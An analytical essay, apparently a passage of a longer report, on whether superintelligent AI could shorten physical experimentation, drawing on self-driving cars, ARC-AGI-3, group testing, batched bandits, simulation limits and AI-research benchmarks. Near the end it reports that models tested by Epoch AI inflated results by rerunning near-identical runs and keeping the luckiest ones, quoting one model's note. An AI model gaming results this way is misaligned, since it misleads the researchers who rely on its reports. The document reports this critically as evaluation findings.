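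In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Kokotajlo's group at the AI Futures Project replied that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours. Any universal speed limit on learning to drive must therefore be very high. The group blames the slow progress of self-driving cars on poor data efficiency and sees no reason why future AIs should not be more data-efficient than humans. It treats data efficiency as another parameter that forecasters should estimate. It also says that people differ in data efficiency by orders of magnitude, but supports this only with the proverb that a word to the wise is sufficient.

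The teenager shows that learning to drive needn't take decades, but twenty hours greatly understates the data involved. By the age of 16, a person has spent about 90,000 waking hours learning how objects move, what pedestrians tend to do and what a road is. To turn right at speed, a motorcyclist has to push the handlebars briefly to the left. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's post, a reader who had taught adults to ride motorcycles said that students do this without being told and often refuse to believe it afterwards. The reader suspected that they were connecting old skills, some perhaps inherited, to new controls. Old skills can apparently also get in the way. Another reader recalled a man who could already ride a bicycle but needed eight months to get used to one with reversed steering.

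A reply in the same discussion accepted that people bring a lot to their first driving lesson, but argued that AIs could do so too. By the thousandth task, a learner can transfer a great deal from the previous 999, so a robot that has learned to walk may have a head start on driving. This seems right, and AI has an additional advantage here. Every teenager needs 16 years of childhood, whereas a company has to give an AI its general background only once and can then copy it. (Whether training in a data centre can supply that background is a separate problem.)

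A bigger weakness in the comparison is that teenagers need little proof that they drive safely to get a license. An examiner watches a learner for less than an hour and finds out almost nothing about how likely she is to kill someone. Society accepts this partly because she will drive only one car at a time, while one piece of software may drive thousands.

Showing that a driver rarely kills anyone takes many miles of driving, however good the driver is. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. If a driverless fleet were exactly that dangerous, it would have a 5% chance of driving 250 million miles without a death. A company that wants 95% confidence that its cars are safer than average therefore needs about 250 million miles with no deaths. A hundred cars travelling day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need more than 11 years to cover that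 distance. Five thousand cars would need less than three months, but regulators may reasonably hesitate to allow that many unproven cars onto the roads, and this is the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

Companies can get evidence sooner from less serious accidents, because these are much more common. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It estimates that its cars were in 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. Human drivers would therefore have had about 1,025 such crashes, or nearly four per million miles. With a difference this large, two or three million miles would usually be enough to show that the cars injure fewer people. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. These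 are the company's own comparisons, but the differences are too large to be due to chance.

Waymo has produced this evidence and is now expanding quickly. In the spring of 2026 it gave 500,000 paid rides a week, twice as many as a year earlier (InsideEVs, *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*). By September it was open to the public in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Google started the project in 2009.

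More data-efficient software would have shortened the part of those 17 years spent learning to drive. It would have done much less to shorten the part spent proving the cars safe, except by making crashes so rare that the early evidence looked better. How far this applies elsewhere depends on how much harm a mistake can do. A factory robot that drops a casting wastes the casting, but the owner can protect people by fencing off the robot. Self-driving cars are therefore a better guide to the pace of new medicines or aircraft than to the pace of Kokotajlo's robot factories.

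### Inherited know-how

Prior learning also explains much of the disagreement about the time travellers in ancient Rome. Patel said he would rather send ordinary modern people, who know that steam engines led to railways, than a superintelligence that knew no history. Kokotajlo would have sent the superintelligence. He thought it could work out that a machine might burn fuel to make steam and that vehicles without horses would transform the economy. He also thought it would then learn faster from building them.

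Knowing that steam engines are possible gives you many bits of information, since it rules out countless other projects. It does not give you the tools to build an engine. James Watt thought of his improved engine in 1765, but his first commercial engines did not run until 1776. One reason was that nobody could bore a large cylinder accurately enough to keep the steam in until John Wilkinson did so with a machine he had developed for cannon. A time traveller with perfect drawings of the engine would have had the same problem, but she would have known from the start that she needed a better boring machine and could have spent those years developing one.

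The Roman example is probably too pessimistic about superintelligence in one respect. An AI in 2028 would have modern machine tools, suppliers and manuals instead of Roman blacksmiths, and could ask experienced workers for advice. But it would have nobody to ask about genuinely new technology. When Alexander cited China's rapid growth as evidence that an economy can advance quickly, Patel replied that China could copy technology from the West, while AIs would have no more advanced civilization to copy nanobots from.

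Henrich's stranded explorers show how little people can learn from bad data. Burke and Wills, for example, ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861 and ate large amounts of flour made from a fern called nardoo, which contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The local Yandruwandha people ate nardoo safely, but the explorers did not prepare it the same way. They grew weaker although their stomachs were full, and both died. The harm came on slowly and looked much like ordinary starvation, so they could learn almost nothing from each meal about what was wrong.

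A superintelligence would have survived if it already knew about the enzyme. If not, it might have suspected the flour sooner than the explorers did, but it would have had to test several explanations while its body was failing. The ethnobotanists Alexander proposed sending to Australia would do better than the explorers mainly because they would bring chemistry and laboratory animals, and could feed nardoo to one group of rats and something else to another. They could also ask the Yandruwandha how to prepare nardoo. A single conversation might give them the result of thousands of years of trial and error, even if nobody could explain why the recipe worked.

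Alexander claimed only that his botanists would need less than 50,000 years, which is obviously true but settles almost nothing. His stronger argument was that a data-efficient AI would begin far behind the locals but catch up quickly, since many copies could divide the work and learn from one another's mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor see an obstacle in ordinary companies, where much of the know-how is unwritten and an AI may have to learn it separately in each one. Copies of an AI could pool what they learn more easily than employees of rival firms can, if the firms allow it.

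### Unfamiliar games

Until recently, the evidence was strong that AI learns less from each trial than people do. Alexander said in April 2025 that AI was much less data-efficient than humans. ARC-AGI-3, a newer test from the ARC Prize Foundation, directly measures how much is learned from each trial in a simple setting, and the best models now do better on it than most people.

The test consists of 135 games, which *Schema* (2026) describes as puzzles on a 64-by-64 grid. Players get no instructions and must experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine the same rules in harder ways. The score depends on how many actions an AI takes compared with a person playing for the first time, and thinking between actions doesn't affect it. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), an AI that needs twice as many actions as the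 human baseline gets only a quarter of the credit, so trying everything at random scores very badly.

In *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize set the baseline by testing 458 members of the public in person in San Francisco. They had one attempt at each game. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. Many players failed (only two of 14 finished one of the public games), so the baseline is probably harder to beat than a typical person's performance.

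When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The record was 7.8% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 raised it to 30.2% later that month. ARC Prize attributed the jump to better logical reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9%. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. Many cheaper models are still below 10%.

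According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It wrote down the rules of each game in a compact notation of its own, a little like algebra, and used them to plan its moves. The leading models did not need much more exploration than people, though ARC Prize had expected that AI would, even after it learned to solve the games.

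Astra's advantage in learning may be larger than these figures suggest, because each level takes a minimum number of moves even for someone who knows all the rules. If that minimum is 20 and the median person takes 50, a player who wastes no moves still uses only 60% fewer moves than the median person. However, the result depends heavily on how much of its earlier thinking the model can keep. Astra scored 99.9% when the system preserved its internal reasoning from one step to the next, but at most 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes.

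If Astra's result carried over to the pump, needing half as many actions as a typical successful player would mean ten rounds instead of 20, which is still far more than three. But Astra is not a superintelligence, and the best score was below 1% only six months earlier, so there is no reason to treat a factor of two as the limit. More seriously, the games leave out much of what makes physical experiments hard. ARC Prize notes that they are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike the real world. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, so a player never has to repeat it 3,140 times to find a small effect. The human players were also ordinary members of the public, whereas an AI designing pumps would be competing with experienced engineers.

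Astra learned more per action than the human players did, but it cost more per game. The run in which it scored 99.9% cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 each, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted. The difference would matter much less to the adhesive laboratory that pays $50,000 for each test, because spending $340 on extra thought before each one would add less than 1% to the cost.

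## Needing fewer rounds: choosing well, testing in parallel, simulating

Besides reading each result more closely, a superintelligence could skip tests that would teach it little, run many tests in parallel, and answer some questions by computer simulation. Human engineers already do all of this, so its advantage from these methods depends on how much room they have left to improve.

### Research taste

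Kokotajlo told Patel that researchers with taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments, run the right ones, while others run useless ones. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark for AI researchers, defines taste more broadly, to include choosing problems and drawing conclusions. It measures the experimental part by the time saved, so a researcher with twice an expert's taste gets the same result in half the time on the same hardware.

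Suppose one in 20 of the pump designs a team thinks of would work, and the team can't tell which. It will have to build 20 on average to find one that works. If its judgement were good enough that one in three of the designs it built worked, it would need to build only three on average.

An AI doesn't need very good judgement to achieve such an improvement. Suppose it thinks of 100 designs, five of which would work, and ranks them before building any. Suppose also that it ranks a working design above a failing one three times out of four. If its errors follow a bell curve, its top-ranked design has about a 31% chance of working, compared with 5% for a design picked at random.

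*AI Research Preference Models* (2026) applies this idea to AI research, where an AI can propose solutions far faster than it can test them. A separate model ranks the untested proposals, and the AI uses its budget to test the most promising. The model only has to predict which proposal would do best, not how well each would do, and the ranking led to better results on the same budget. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), AI systems in an earlier experiment could predict which of two research ideas would do better, and sometimes did so better than human experts. Extra copies of an AI and faster thinking help little while everyone waits for a test, but they help here because an AI can think up and rank designs without a workshop.

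However, the AI needs some basis for its ranking. It has none when guessing the code to a combination lock, and it may have almost none at first for a new kind of material. Its errors may also have a common cause. If the AI is wrong about how a certain alloy wears, its ten top-ranked designs may all use that alloy and all fail.

### Accidents and plans

Taste matters less if inventions come mostly from luck, as Patel suspects. He says that Thomas Newcomen and James Watt were just tinkering when they developed the steam engine, and that the Wright brothers seem to have just experimented with aeroplanes. He knew of no clear case in which inventors drew up a roadmap and worked backwards from it.

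The history only partly supports him. Newcomen set out to pump water from mines and worked on the problem for years before his first successful engine ran in 1712. But Mårten Triewald, a Swedish engineer who knew the early engines, wrote that Newcomen discovered a crucial step by accident. Cold water leaked into the cylinder through a flaw in the metal, and the steam condensed so suddenly that the piston crashed down and broke part of the machine. After that, Newcomen sprayed cold water into the cylinder on purpose.

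Watt came to the problem by chance, when the University of Glasgow gave him a model of Newcomen's engine to repair. He methodically measured the steam and found that each stroke used several times as much as the cylinder could hold, because the cold water had chilled the metal. He had no theory of thermodynamics, as Patel says, but he knew what he was trying to fix, and he fixed it by condensing the steam in a separate vessel.

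The Wright brothers fit Patel's description worst. When their 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had calculated from published tables, they built a small wind tunnel and tested some 200 model wings in about two months. They based their 1902 glider on the results, and it flew well. They could fly at Kitty Hawk for only a few weeks each year, so testing that many wings on full-size gliders would have taken far longer than a lifetime.

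Alexander replied to Patel that accidental discoveries usually happen to very clever people who have spent years on something related, so better researchers have more chances of making one. His example was the diabetes and weight-loss drug Ozempic, which he traced to the venom of a lizard, the Gila monster.

The real story involved both luck and planning. Researchers knew that a human hormone called GLP-1 lowers blood sugar, but the body breaks it down too quickly for it to work as a medicine, according to the University of Queensland's *The rise of Ozempic*. Separately, a government scientist noticed that Gila monster venom inflamed the pancreases of test animals. John Eng, an endocrinologist looking for ways to control diabetes, followed this up in the early 1990s, according to Nautilus' *How the Gila Monster Gave the World Ozempic*. In the venom he found exendin-4, which acts on the same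 receptor as GLP-1 but lasts much longer.

Ozempic, however, is based on human GLP-1 rather than the lizard's molecule. Chemists altered GLP-1 to resist breakdown, as exendin-4 does, and attached a fatty acid that binds it to a blood protein, as the American Council on Science and Health's *Ripples of Discovery Created a New Wave of Weight-loss Medications* explains. A good enough chemist who knew why GLP-1 failed might have tried this without the lizard. American regulators approved Ozempic in 2017, about 25 years after Eng's discovery, so most of the delay came after the lucky discovery.

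Kokotajlo argued that AI discoveries aren't mostly luck, citing small companies that overtook giants. If discoveries were mostly random, he said, the companies that ran the most experiments would make proportionally faster progress, and they rarely do. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because plenty of small companies with a vision and good researchers failed, and we mostly hear about the winners. The winners also learned from the giants' experiments. OpenAI, for example, built its language models on the transformer, a design that Google researchers had published.

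Repeated success is better evidence. Amodei, who used to work in biology, says that a tiny number of researchers make most of the field's major discoveries, and that the same people often make more than one. Frederick Sanger, for example, won one Nobel Prize for working out the structure of insulin and another for a method of sequencing DNA. Success also brings money and good students, which must explain some of this pattern but probably not all of it.

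Even if Patel were entirely right about luck, progress wouldn't have to be slow. Random trials don't depend on one another's results, so anyone with enough laboratories could run them all at once. Alexander suggested that AIs might catalogue every molecule in living things, which would include whatever is in lizard venom. Trials that nobody can design until others have finished would slow the AIs down.

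### Testing everything at once

In some problems, waiting for each result before choosing the next test doesn't reduce the number of tests needed. The perfect search for a battery coating took 20 tests, one after another, each of which halved the list of candidates. If testers can mix the candidates together, they can often get the same answer by running the same number of tests in a single round.

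In 1943, when the American army was screening recruits for syphilis, Robert Dorfman proposed mixing blood samples from many recruits and testing the mixture. A negative result clears all of them (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2019, *Group Testing*).

Suppose exactly one of a million items is faulty, and the items are numbered from 0 to 999,999 in binary, with 20 digits each. The first test pools every item whose first digit is 1, the second pools every item whose second digit is 1, and so on. A pool tests positive if the faulty item's number has a 1 in that position and negative if it has a 0, so the 20 results give the item's number. With eight items, three tests would be enough. If item 5 (101 in binary) were faulty, the first and third pools would test positive and the second negative.

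The laboratory can prepare all 20 pools in advance, so the search takes one round instead of 20. No method could work with fewer tests, because 19 tests have only 524,288 possible patterns of results, too few to give each of the million items its own. Aldridge and colleagues point out that this argument holds whether or not the testers see each result before designing the next test.

When more items are faulty, finishing in a single round can take more tests than the minimum. If ten of the million items are faulty, the same counting argument gives a minimum of 178 tests. A simple one-round method puts each item into each pool with a one in 11 chance, then clears every item that appears in a negative pool. This finds all ten with 99% reliability in about 520 tests. A laboratory short of time but not money would accept running about three times the minimum number of tests to finish in one round.

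Pooling works for blood, although too much healthy blood can dilute a positive sample until the test misses it. Battery coatings can't be pooled, because mixing half a million of them would make a different coating. Engineers can do something similar to pooling by changing many features of a design at once. The Plackett–Burman design, a statistical plan from 1946, lets them study 11 features of a pump by building 12 pumps at the same time. Each feature takes one setting in six pumps and another in the other six, so all 12 pumps provide evidence about every feature. The results can mislead if features interact, for example if a wider inlet helps only when the pump runs faster.

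Results are usually noisy too, and testers may care how many bad outcomes their tests cause. Mathematicians study this with a model called the multi-armed bandit, after the slot machine. A player has a fixed number of plays on several machines, whose average payouts differ and are unknown to her. Her regret is how much less she wins on average than if she had played the best machine every time. In the batched version, she must choose all the plays in a round before she sees any of that round's results. A clinical trial that treats patients in groups has the same structure.

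Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, worked out how regret depends on the number of rounds. With *T* plays and *M* rounds, the worst-case regret of the best strategy grows roughly as

*T* to the power 1 ÷ (2 − 2^(1−*M*))

The power is 1 for one round, 2/3 for two and 4/7 for three, and it approaches 1/2 as the number of rounds grows. The table applies this to a million plays. It leaves out the number of machines and some slowly growing factors, so only the comparison between rows is meaningful.

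| Rounds | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 1,250 |
| 1,000,000 (one per play) | 1,000 |

Five rounds are therefore nearly as good as a million. The number of rounds needed for near-optimal results grows like log log *T*, where *T* is the number of plays. In base 2, this is about 4.3 for a million plays and 5.3 for a trillion, so squaring the number of plays adds only one round.

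A simple elimination method achieves this. In each round before the last, the player tries every remaining machine equally often, then drops those that are clearly worse. The player spends the last round on the best machine left. With three rounds and a million plays, the first round would end after about 2,700 plays and the second after about 139,000. The first round is short because some machines may be terrible. Any machine that survives it is probably not much worse than the best, so the player can try it many more times without losing much.

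Stricter standards require more rounds. The worst case is when the machines are hard to tell apart. If the best machine is clearly ahead, a player who learns after every play does much better than the table suggests, so matching her takes more rounds. According to *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019), the number of rounds needed is then proportional to log *T*, which for a million plays is about 14 using the natural log or 20 using base 2. *Batched bandit problems* (2015) notes that clinical researchers often use far fewer rounds.

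An engineer at a test bench has an easier task, because a bad result there harms nobody and she only wants to find the best design. *Optimal Batched Best Arm Identification* (2023) gives a method for this task that, as the required certainty approaches 100%, needs three rounds on average and no more tests than the best possible method.

All of these results assume that the engineer can list her options before she starts. She could find the best of 1,000 pump designs in a few rounds, but she may think of the design she needs only after seeing why those 1,000 fell short.

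### When one test has to wait for another

Serial dependence means that one experiment cannot be designed or run until another has finished. In *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization*, Balkanski and Singer (2018) proved that serial dependence can make parallel tests almost worthless. Arkadi Nemirovski had published a similar result for a slightly different problem in 1994.

In this problem, a learner looks for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped landscape with a great many dimensions by measuring its height at points she chooses. The height is the largest of several terms, each with its own hidden pattern, and a measurement reveals nothing about the smaller terms. The second term almost always stays hidden until the learner has found the first pattern, the third until she has found the second, and so on. After *r* rounds, the best guaranteed error is proportional to 1 ÷ √(*r*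 + 1), whether she takes one measurement per round or thousands, so halving the error takes about four times as many rounds.

A machine that breaks at its weakest part poses a similar problem. If an engineer runs 100 copies of a rocket engine until they fail, she may see the same valve burst 100 times. She will learn about the next weakest part only after fixing the valve. But the proof assumes that the learner can measure only the height. An engineer can attach sensors to every part, notice that a pipe was also close to bursting, and fix both before the next test. Better instruments and theories can therefore reduce how many rounds of testing she needs, and a superintelligence would probably be good at devising them.

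Balkanski and Singer contrast their result with problems that parallel tests can solve in far fewer rounds. One is choosing a set of items, such as sites for air-quality sensors, when each addition is worth less than the last. For 1,000 possible sites, recent methods cut the number of rounds from about 1,000 to about ten.

Whole technologies can depend on one another in the same way. In Patel's example of cancer in the 1960s, finding the cure first requires simulating a cell, which requires building chip factories and then improving them for 40 years.

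Chips improved by a generation roughly every two years, so 40 years is about 20 generations. Suppose each generation needs the one before it and takes three rounds of trial chips. At today's typical 120 days per round, the rounds alone would take nearly 20 years, however many superintelligences worked on them. If urgent batches took 15 days, which is Rapidus's target, the rounds would take two and a half years. (Chips in the 1960s had fewer layers and took less time to make, but these estimates leave out the time to build the factories.) The superintelligences might also skip generations. Manufacturers released many of the intermediate chips partly because sales of one generation paid for the next, and a government that wanted faster progress could pay for the research directly.

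Alexander's answer that there may be other routes to a cure is a good one, because a project takes only as long as its quickest route. In the 1960s, doctors began to cure some cancers, including childhood leukaemia and Hodgkin lymphoma, by trying combinations of drugs on patients, without any simulation of a cell. Many other cancers still have no cure, and the quickest route to curing some of them may well be long.

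Amodei thinks many of biology's major discoveries, "perhaps most", are independent of one another, so researchers could work on them at the same time. He estimates that the field makes about one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of its progress. His examples include CRISPR gene editing, genome sequencing, new kinds of microscope, mRNA vaccines, and optogenetics, a way of making neurons fire by shining light on them. He expects many more talented researchers to raise the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold.

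He gives three reasons. Some researchers make several major discoveries, successful projects are often small ones that nobody thought promising, and he thinks many discoveries could have come years earlier. For instance, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

These are good reasons to think that talent matters, but they don't show that the discoveries were independent. CRISPR is a doubtful example of an independent discovery. Biologists noticed the repeated DNA sequences in 1987, but nobody proposed that they were part of an immune system until 2005. The main clue was that the DNA between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, and biologists could see this only once they had sequenced enough viruses. Laboratory experiments confirmed the idea in 2007, and gene editing followed in 2012. Much of the 25-year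 wait was therefore for sequencing data, and sequencing is another tool on Amodei's list. More ingenuity might have saved five or ten years. But optogenetics and CRISPR didn't depend on each other, so Amodei may be right about most pairs of tools.

His forecast allows for the fact that some experiments must wait for the results of others. He expects AI to deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in that time but very sceptical of 100 years in one, although both would be roughly a hundredfold speed-up. Ten years leave time for several rounds of animal experiments and new instruments, while in one year a lot would have to work the first time. Running projects in parallel gets more done but doesn't shorten any one project.

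### Replacing tests with simulations

If engineers can calculate how a design will behave, they don't have to build it to find out. Alexander told Patel this might help even with a project as large as a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the sun. If humans now do about half their development by simulation and half by testing, he said, AIs might quickly reach 90% simulation and 10% testing. They would also build faster, and so try their best 50 designs in the first two years.

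Going from 50% testing to 10% would cut physical tests by a factor of five if the total number of questions stayed the same. Cutting them by a factor of ten would require 95% simulation. Even in Alexander's scenario, the AIs build and test a new design every two weeks.

Aircraft designers have already achieved a reduction of about this size in wing testing. Boeing tested more than 50 wing designs in wind tunnels for the 767, which it developed around 1980. For the plane that became the 787, it expected to test no more than a dozen, because computer simulations of airflow could rule out the rest (Boeing, 2003). *Contributions of CFD to the 787*, a presentation by a Boeing engineer, reports a fall from 77 wings to 11 (Ball, 2008).

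However, Boeing (2004) expected to use more than 15,000 hours of wind tunnel time on the new plane, which would occupy a single tunnel day and night for 20 months. Simulation had reduced the number of candidates, but the engineers still measured the remaining ones in great detail. Simulation didn't make the whole project quick either. Boeing planned to have the plane in service in 2008, but the first passengers flew in 2011.

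Predicting protein structure is a more complete success. Working out a protein's shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, can often predict it in minutes, and by 2022 the company had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Amodei cites it as proof that AI can solve an important problem much better than people had, despite their decades of physical modelling. But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had collected over half a century. To predict how robot joints wear, an AI would first need a comparable collection of data on worn joints, or a theory good enough to make that data unnecessary.

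Simulations fail for several reasons, and more intelligence would help with some more than others. Chaos is perhaps the hardest to overcome. Errors in weather forecasts double about every two days, so measurements twice as accurate would extend a useful forecast by only about two days. Measurements 1,000 times as accurate would add 20 days at most, and probably fewer, because errors in small details grow faster. But chaos may matter less to engineers than this suggests. The air around a wing is chaotic too, but designers mostly care about the average lift and drag, so they don't need to predict every eddy.

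Sometimes the equations are known but take too much computation to solve. Calculating every eddy around a wing takes roughly 1,000 times as much computation if the wing is ten times as large, so engineers use approximate formulas for the smallest eddies and check them against measurements. A superintelligence would presumably find better approximations, and more chips would help too.

In other cases nobody has measured the numbers that the simulation needs. A model of a living cell has to include how much of each protein is present and how quickly thousands of reactions run. Amodei, who collected data on proteins as a researcher, says that such data is noisy and often doesn't show which type of cell a protein came from, where in the cell it was, or at what stage of the cell's life. No amount of computation can supply these numbers, so somebody has to do the experiments first. (Some critics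 of fast forecasts say that markets can't be simulated at all.)

The most troublesome failures are those nobody knows to look for. The 787 was the first large airliner with wings made mostly of carbon fibre. In November 2008, Boeing loaded a full-size, 50-foot section of the wing structure until it broke. The section withstood one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, as the rules require. Smithsonian Magazine's *Then & Now Under Stress* quotes a Boeing vice president describing the basis of certification as "analysis supported by test".

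Six months later, engineers bent the wings of a complete airframe upwards. When the wings had bent about 18 feet, under slightly more than the greatest expected load, layers of carbon fibre began to separate where the wings join the body. Boeing's computer models had not predicted this, according to Aerospace Testing International. Boeing blamed manufacturing, while insiders blamed the design. The problem affected a few square inches on each side, but fixing it took half a year. The engineers had to reinforce 34 places along the joint, and the plane passed the repeat test at the end of November 2009.

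A superintelligence might have found the weakness from the drawings. If the manufacturing was at fault, it would also have needed to know how the factory made the parts, which the drawings don't show. Ball raised a related worry before the failure, asking where engineers would get their "gut feel" as they simulated more and tested less. Research taste depends on experience of how things go wrong, so an AI that cut its physical tests too far might become worse at choosing which tests to run.

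Better taste and better simulation also overlap, since both save the engineer from building designs that would have failed for foreseeable reasons. A fivefold saving from each would therefore not combine into a 25-fold saving. Suppose the human team spends 12 of its 20 rounds on pumps with foreseeable faults, five on comparing known options, and three on failures that nobody expected. A superintelligence might avoid the first 12 and compare all the options in one round, but still run into the three unexpected failures one after another. It would need four rounds, or about 24 weeks. If eight of the human team's 20 rounds had gone on unexpected failures, the superintelligence would need nine rounds, or about 55 weeks.

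A superintelligence would foresee some of the failures that surprise human engineers. But it would probably also try designs further from anything people have built, as Boeing did with its carbon-fibre wing, and those designs are the most likely to fail in ways nobody has thought to simulate.

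## What current AI achieves with experiments

Today's AI is not superintelligent, but it already plans experiments, and researchers have measured how well it does so. Most of their measurements come from AI research, where a round of experiments takes hours or days. The rest come from laboratories, where each round includes slow physical work. Success in AI research is therefore only weak evidence that AI will succeed in laboratories.

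### Choosing experiments in AI research

*TasteVal*, which measures taste by the time it saves, is probably the best test so far of whether an AI learns more from an experiment than an expert does. Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn built it from eight open-ended problems on subjects like choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The AI being tested describes an experiment in words, and a second AI writes all the code and runs it. The first AI then reads the results and designs the next experiment. The second AI is always the same model, so good programming can't make up for a badly chosen experiment. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip, or after 120 hours in total.

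Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each problem with the same chip, time limits and programming AI, and the best attempt became the standard for that problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this standard, so it would typically need about 17 hours of computing to reach a score that took the best expert all 40. Its attempts cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts', including their pay.

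This result is evidence of more learning per hour of experiment, measured against human experts rather than random search. The comparison is demanding because it sets the AI's average attempt against the best human one. However, the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because the AI's advantage varied enormously from problem to problem.

If the pump-building AI had the same advantage, it would need about nine rounds instead of 20 and would finish in 55 weeks, 3.7 times as fast as the human team. That speedup would be well short of tenfold, and nobody knows whether the advantage would carry over to pumps.

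The advantage is growing quickly. Leading models' efficiency on *TasteVal* has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Final scores have improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. The two trends can differ because progress on a problem usually slows as an attempt goes on. Suppose an expert's score rises by 0.1 every time she doubles her computing hours, and reaches 1.0 after 40 hours. An AI that scores 0.1 more than she does at every stage will reach 1.0 after 20 hours, which makes it twice as efficient even though its score at 40 hours is only 10% higher. A factory that needs a motor to meet a fixed specification would benefit from the faster trend, while one that wants the best possible motor might benefit only from the slower one.

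*TasteVal* gives its researchers a quick and reliable score after every experiment, which real research often doesn't. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the human standard to 0.54. The experts had the score on these problems, so the 0.54 isn't a fair comparison with people, and four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. The models also handled chance variation worse than the experts. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs and then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run to check for this variation.

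Two smaller experiments bear on what an AI could do while it waits for a result. In the first, Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments instead of sitting idle. It began to write down numerical predictions and to decide in advance what would make it abandon an experiment. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38 and its cost by 53%, though the efficiency gain could be due to chance. A superintelligence with six weeks to wait for each pump test could do much more of this. In the second, models predicted the scores of experiments that others had already run, which matters because an experiment doesn't need to be run if its result can be predicted reliably. Random variation sets a minimum average error for any forecaster. The best models' error was about halfway between that minimum and the error from guessing that each score would equal the previous one.

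Models are also getting better at learning from practice. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that the newest models improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game.

### Inventing a method

The best entries on *TasteVal* mostly combined or adapted known techniques. An AI with access to the web checked 540 of the models' entries and found no component that was new to the literature. The experts' entries contained none either, so *TasteVal* can't show whether AI is worse than people at invention.

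*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that comes closer to measuring this. Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a strong existing training method and asked each to invent a better one. Each model had no internet access and 3,000 hours of chip time, 75 times as much as an attempt on *TasteVal*. Epoch AI then compared the models' results with a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method.

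On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement. But it made training much slower, and adjusting for this lowers the figure to 15%. The improvement also seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical runs and keeping the luckiest ones. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. An engineer who trusted such a result would design the next prototype around an improvement that didn't exist, and might lose weeks before finding out. Owen and Bye conclude that people would have to check all the AI's research carefully.

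The human method is a hard standard because it had already succeeded. Many human teams would also have found nothing as good after 3,000 hours of chip time. But the human method was probably in the training data of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, and they still didn't match its results, so a lack of ideas wasn't the models' only problem.

A newsletter post, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

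Models also don't seem to be good at judging which projects are worth starting, a skill *TasteVal* doesn't test. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. However, nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked, so the study doesn't show whether the researchers' choices were right.

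### The pace of a whole company

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers people and AIs working together. METR had the equivalent of two and a half staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff numbers. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

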